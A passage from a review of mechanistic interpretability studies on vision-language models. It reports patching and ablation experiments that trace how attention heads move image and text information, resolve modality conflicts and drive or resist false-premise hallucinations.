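| Naming an object | Photographs | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Placing one object relative to another | Coloured shapes | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Placing one object relative to another | Photographs | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Placing an object within the picture | Coloured shapes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
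| Placing an object within the picture | Photographs | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Kim and colleagues studied object naming, for which the last token takes its information directly from the image. Of the six question types used by Zhang and colleagues, several concern positions and three list the possible answers. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the answers shifted even object naming towards the text route. The findings of Kim and Zhang can therefore both be correct for their own tasks.

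To see when information moves, Salazar and colleagues also patched one layer at a time. If $y'$ is the answer for the second picture, they measured

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(y') - P_1(y')}{P_2(y') - P_1(y')}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities in the unedited runs on the two pictures. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully switched the answer. For questions about relative position, patching the image tokens worked only in the earlier layers. After the middle of the network, patching the text tokens worked instead. For object naming, patching the text tokens had no effect in any layer.

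The routes can also replace each other. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route, the models switched to the text route and still answered correctly. A blocking experiment can therefore make a route look unused when the model normally uses it. This weakens one part of Zhang and colleagues' evidence, which is that stopping the last token from attending to the image had only a small effect.

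### Finding the letter inside a star

Patching whole tokens does not show which heads are involved or what kind of information they move. Gandikota and colleagues investigated both questions in Qwen3-VL-8B, using a strip of four panels that each contain the outline of a shape with a capital letter inside it. The question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model predicts the letter at the colon token.

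They copied internal values from one run, the source, into another, the target. The two runs have different pictures and different questions, as in this made-up pair:

| Run | Question asks for | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Star | Star, A | Heart, B | Circle, C | Square, D |
| Source | Heart | Circle, W | Square, X | Star, Y | Heart, Z |

Without a patch, the target's answer is A. After a patch, the answer reveals what the copied values contained:

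- A: nothing that affects the answer.
- B: the request for a heart, which the model then finds in the target's picture.
- C: the source's layout, in which the star is in panel 3.
- D: a pointer to panel 4, where the source's answer is.
- Z: the source's finished answer.

Gandikota and colleagues first copied the whole residual stream at the colon, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the answer almost always stayed at A. It shifted to D between layers 23 and 29, most often at layer 24 (78.6 per cent of cases), and to Z from layer 30. The residual stream at the colon therefore holds the location of the answer in earlier layers than the answer.

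To find the heads responsible, they patched each of the model's 1,152 heads separately on 200 pairs. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to keep, then tested the chosen group on 500 new pairs. The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones.

| Heads | Where the patch applies | What it copies from the source | Effect on the answer | Selected heads | Random heads |
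|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads, layers 15–21 | The word "star" | Output | Changes to D | 85.9% | At most 0.1% |
| 16 relay heads, mostly layers 19–23 | Colon | Values of text tokens | Changes to D | 87.5% | At most 0.1% |
| 32 gaze heads, layers 19–34 | Colon | Queries | Changes to D | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| The same 32 gaze heads | Colon | Values of image tokens | Changes to W | 93.7% | 0.0% |
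| 16 language heads, layers 19–35 | Last prompt token and generated tokens | Output | Same shape named in another language | 95.3% | 0.0% |

The binding heads match the word "star" to a panel. Copying the queries of eight heads at this word changed the answer to B in 81.0 per cent of cases, so the queries encode the request. Giving eight heads the keys of the source's image tokens changed it to C in 83.1 per cent, so the keys encode the layout. Most of these heads were binding heads. When the binding heads used the source's image values instead, the answer stayed at A in 95.4 per cent of cases, so these heads output the location of the star rather than the letter inside it.

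This suggests another interpretation of the blocking experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image could cause errors even if those tokens supply only where to look in the image and the last token retrieves the content directly from it.

The relay heads copy the location from "star" to the colon. To check that they carried nothing else from the source, Gandikota and colleagues patched only the binding heads in one copy of the target run. They then copied the relay heads' values from that run into an unedited copy, and the answer changed to D in 89.0 per cent of cases. Blocking the relay heads from attending to text left only 7.8 per cent of answers correct, compared with 99.8 per cent when random heads were blocked instead. This model therefore answers a question about a picture partly by using heads that move information between text tokens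 at this step.

The gaze heads use the location to form queries that match the right panel, then copy its letter to the colon. When the gaze heads used the source's image values, the answer changed to W, which is the source's letter in the panel the target's question asks about. In another test, only the word "star" and the 32 gaze heads at the colon could attend to the image. The model still answered correctly 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent when random heads replaced the gaze heads.

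A letter is the same in English and French, so Gandikota and colleagues studied the last step with coloured shapes, asking the model to name a shape in English, German, French or Chinese. Copying the gaze heads' output from a run in another language changed the shape in 82.0 per cent of cases but never the language. Copying the language heads' output changed only the language.

The word itself comes from the late MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the language heads but kept the last three MLPs at their original values, the language changed in only 0.9 per cent of cases.

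The set of gaze heads depends partly on what the panels show. When the panels contained small drawings of objects, copying the output of the same 32 heads changed the named object in only 9.8 per cent of cases. A new search on that task found 32 heads for which the figure was 86.1 per cent.

### Heads found by patching and heads found by attention

The 32 gaze heads found by patching did better on both tests than the 100 heads Gandikota and Bau had chosen by attention on comic strips. But the two groups were chosen using different tasks as well as different methods, so Gandikota and colleagues ranked all the heads again by attention on the letter task.

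| How the heads were chosen | Number of heads | Queries copied: answer from the source's panel | Image values copied: source's letter from the target's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, letter task | 32 | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| Attention, letter task | 32 | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Attention, letter task | 100 | 65.3% | 93.4% |
| Attention, comic strips | 100 | 64.2% | 50.0% |

On the letter task, 100 heads chosen by attention supplied the letter as well as the 32 chosen by patching. Much of the gap between 93.7 and 50.0 per cent therefore came from using comic strips rather than from using attention, although patching needed far fewer heads.

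The gap in the query test remained even when the task was the same. But this test uses the same kind of patch as the search for the 32 heads, which gives those heads an advantage.

Attention to the image was much less useful for finding the heads involved in the other steps. The top 100 heads from the comic strips include only 4 of the 16 relay heads and none of the 16 language heads. Even a perfect list of the heads that attend to the relevant panel would leave out much of the route to the answer.

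### A second path when the gaze heads are blocked

Blocking the gaze heads at the colon from attending to the image left 88.2 per cent of answers correct. Gandikota and colleagues looked for other heads at the colon that might take over but found none. Instead, the tokens between "star" and the colon can copy the letter from the image, and the colon can then get it from those tokens. Blocking only these tokens from the image left 96.4 per cent of answers correct, but blocking both them and the gaze heads left 2.6 per cent.

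Blocking every head at the colon from attending to the image left 98.5 per cent of answers correct, a higher share than when only the 32 gaze heads were blocked. Some of the errors in the gaze-head test may therefore come from the unusual combination of blocked and unblocked heads rather than the loss of the letter.

The gaze heads still contribute to the answer in normal use, despite the second path. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the binding heads but kept the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the answer stayed at A in 98.4 per cent of cases, so a new pointer almost always has to reach the gaze heads to change the answer.

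The second path could also explain why Kadir and Sonntag measured no loss when they blocked heads found with Gandikota and Bau's method.

### Tracking position in a list

Some questions require the model to list several answers. Gandikota and colleagues showed the model six panels and asked for the letter inside each star or heart. The model wrote the letters from left to right, separated by commas. To avoid repeating a letter, it needs some record of what it has already written.

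This record could be a count, a set of finished panels or a position in the image. To find out which, they used a source run that had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The target run had written nothing, and its question asked for hearts, which were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. They copied the residual stream from the source's last comma to the target's colon. Each kind of record predicts a different next letter:

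- A count of two would skip two hearts and give the letter in panel 3.
- A set containing panels 2 and 4 would give the letter in panel 1.
- A position at panel 4 would give the letter in panel 6.

Copying from layers 13 to 18 mostly gave the letter in panel 3, as expected if these layers carry a count. At layer 20, copying gave the letter in panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases. The model first counts the letters it has written, then converts its progress into a position, which Gandikota and colleagues call a cursor.

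The binding heads also set the cursor. At the last letter written, they match that letter to its panel, much as they match the word "star" to a panel in the single-answer task. In one test, the binding heads used keys from an image in which the last written letter was one panel further right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0 per cent when random heads used those keys.

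Without this information, the model often repeats itself. Blocking the comma from attending to the last letter made the model write the same letter again in 67.8 per cent of cases. On ordinary photographs, blocking attention to the object the model had just described made it name that object again in 79.6 per cent of cases.

The choice of the next panel forms at the comma, between layers 20 and 25. It does not depend on a small group of heads, although some other steps between the image and the answer do. Zeroing up to 64 of the heads most likely to be responsible, at that position and in those layers, left at least 87 per cent of answers unchanged.

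### Other model sizes and designs

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the search in three Qwen3-VL models and found binding, relay and gaze heads in each. Copying the gaze heads' queries changed the answer to the source's panel in 63.5 per cent of cases in the 2-billion-parameter model, 75.5 per cent in the 4-billion model and 90.0 per cent in the 32-billion model.

The models differ more in how much they depend on these heads. Blocking the binding heads from the image left the 2-billion-parameter model with 12.0 per cent of its answers, the 4-billion model with 57.5 per cent, the 8-billion model with 84.9 per cent and the 32-billion model with all of them. Blocking the largest model's relay heads also did no harm. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that larger models have more redundant heads.

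Evidence from other model families is less detailed because Gandikota and colleagues patched tokens in them instead of searching for heads. Copying the residual stream at the colon moved the pointer in 84.0 per cent of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, 68.0 per cent in Pixtral and 65.5 per cent in InternVL3, but only 38.5 per cent in Idefics3 and 30.5 per cent in Gemma 3. Choosing a panel at random would give 25 per cent. Idefics3 and Gemma 3 may spread the location over several tokens.

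All these models put image tokens in the same sequence as text. BLIP, an older model, instead brings in the image through cross-attention layers. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) compares BLIP's attention heads with LLaVA's by patching activations between runs on pairs of images that differ in meaning. Earlier patching work on BLIP added random noise to the image.

The comparison identified some heads that detect objects, some that suppress objects and some that suppress outliers. Heads in both models suppressed outliers, but only BLIP's cross-attention heads detected and suppressed objects, the two functions that connect words to objects in the image.

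The result does not extend to every model without cross-attention, since Qwen3-VL's binding and gaze heads are self-attention heads that connect words to places in an image. The contrast between BLIP and LLaVA may instead reflect how easy the functions are to find. A cross-attention head can attend only to the image, while LLaVA's heads process images and text together and may spread the same function across many heads. The two models also differ in their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of cross-attention.

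### When the image and the text disagree

In the star example, the text specifies what to find and the image contains the answer. The route is harder to predict when both contain an answer. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (July 2025), Hua, Yun and Pavlick paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either what the image showed or what the caption described.

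The models differed in which modality they favoured. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when the question was about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL did well on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, but usually reported the caption on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures.

The models made mistakes even though their internal vectors contained the information they needed. Simple classifiers trained on these vectors could recover both the pictured object and the object in the caption, and could detect that the two disagreed. Accuracy was higher when the vectors in the last layer grouped more clearly by the requested modality than by the other one, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and questions.

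Hua, Yun and Pavlick then scaled the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL at the last token. They found "router heads", which favour whichever modality the question asks about, and "promotion heads", which always favour the same modality. The table shows accuracy after multiplying one head's output by 10.

| Head | Pascal VOC, asked about image | Pascal VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-10, asked about image | CIFAR-10, asked about caption |
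|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image promotion head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption promotion head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

The heads were chosen using Pascal VOC, so the CIFAR-10 results are the better test. The promotion heads had the expected effect in both directions. The router head helped with image questions but could not improve caption accuracy, which was already near 100 per cent. On a set of bird pictures with false colour captions, it lowered caption accuracy by 4.9 points. Multiplying a head's output by 10 takes it far outside its normal range, so the results do not show how much a head normally contributes.

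### Heads that enforce the instruction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, studied similar conflicts but looked for the tokens where the model settles on one modality. They blocked attention between the image, the accompanying text, the instruction and the generated answer. Preventing the instruction from attending to the image or text did far more damage than preventing the answer from doing so.

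The effect came from the words that name the modality. Blocking a nearby formatting instruction, such as a request for a single-word answer, made little difference. In deep layers, the provisional answer at the instruction tokens matched the final answer in over 95 per cent of cases. Information in these conflicts therefore takes a text route, as it does for the questions about relative position in Salazar and colleagues' experiments.

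To find the heads responsible, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured how much each head's output at the instruction tokens favoured the requested modality's answer over the competing one. In shallow layers, attention brought in both answers about equally. A few heads in deep layers then strengthened the requested modality's answer.

Zeroing the top 40 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 5 per cent of the total, at the instruction tokens reduced the rate of following an instruction to use the text by around 60 percentage points. The test used only examples where the model had originally followed the instruction. Zeroing 40 random heads had minimal effect.

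They also measured general ability, including on text-only tasks, which most of the ablation studies of image heads did not include. The table shows results on TextVQA, MMLU and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows written instructions.

| Heads zeroed | TextVQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 68.3% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 67.8% | 65.7% |
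| 30 | 63.3% | 66.9% | 65.3% |

Zeroing up to 30 heads causes only small losses on the general tests, but the 60-point drop comes from zeroing 40. The comparison still supports a specialised role, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that zeroing 30 heads already reduces instruction-following substantially. However, these heads specialise in applying an instruction rather than in processing images.

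Amplifying the top 30 heads corrected up to about 60 per cent of the answers that had ignored the instruction. Amplifying random heads helped less, and very strong amplification damaged the model's general use of language.

The heads used to follow an instruction to use the image were largely different from those used to follow an instruction to use the text. A few ranked highly for both, but zeroing only these shared heads had a negligible effect. This is compatible with Hua, Yun and Pavlick's finding of router heads, because a head can improve answers when its output is made ten times stronger and still be unnecessary in normal use. The two studies also intervened at different tokens.

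### Heads that accept or resist a false premise

A conflict can also come from the question itself, for example if it mentions an object that is not in the picture. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues compared such questions with neutral ones about the same image. They first measured how strongly the model preferred the false answer:

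$$L = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{correct answer})$$

For each head, the researchers copied its activation from the run with the neutral question into the run with the misleading one. The head's score is the average fall in $L$ across 256 examples. In a hypothetical case, if $L$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the score is 0.5, and the head had been pushing the model towards the false answer. If $L$ instead rises to 2.3, the score is −0.3, and the head had been pushing the model away from that answer.

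All five models had both driving and resisting heads. On average, the driving scores added up to 1.51 times the resisting scores. Resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2 per cent of the total resisting score, compared with 14.0 per cent of the driving total for the top five driving heads.

Both groups of heads are mostly in middle and deep layers, so depth alone is unlikely to explain why ablating them had opposite effects. Jiang and colleagues found the driving heads using false-premise questions about objects, but ablating these heads also reduced false answers about attributes such as colour.

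| Model | Objects, before | Objects, after | Attributes, before | Attributes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 65.4% | 33.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 84.9% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 94.3% | 77.4% |

Both runs use the same image, so a score measures how a head responds to a change in the question. The scores do not show whether the driving heads specialise in text, because a driving head might copy the false premise or it might fetch image content that the premise has made seem relevant.

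Always removing the driving heads could harm answers to ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to detect conflicts from the resisting heads' activations, and zeroed the driving heads only when it detected one. For questions about objects, this lowered LLaVA-NeXT's rate of false answers from 44.4 to 26.2 per cent and its accuracy on neutral questions from 71.9 to 70.0 per cent. In InternVL3, false answers fell from 69.0 to 46.8 per cent, but accuracy on neutral questions fell from 73.5 to 68.8 per cent. Either the classifier sometimes detects a conflict where there is none, or InternVL3 also needs some of these heads for ordinary questions.
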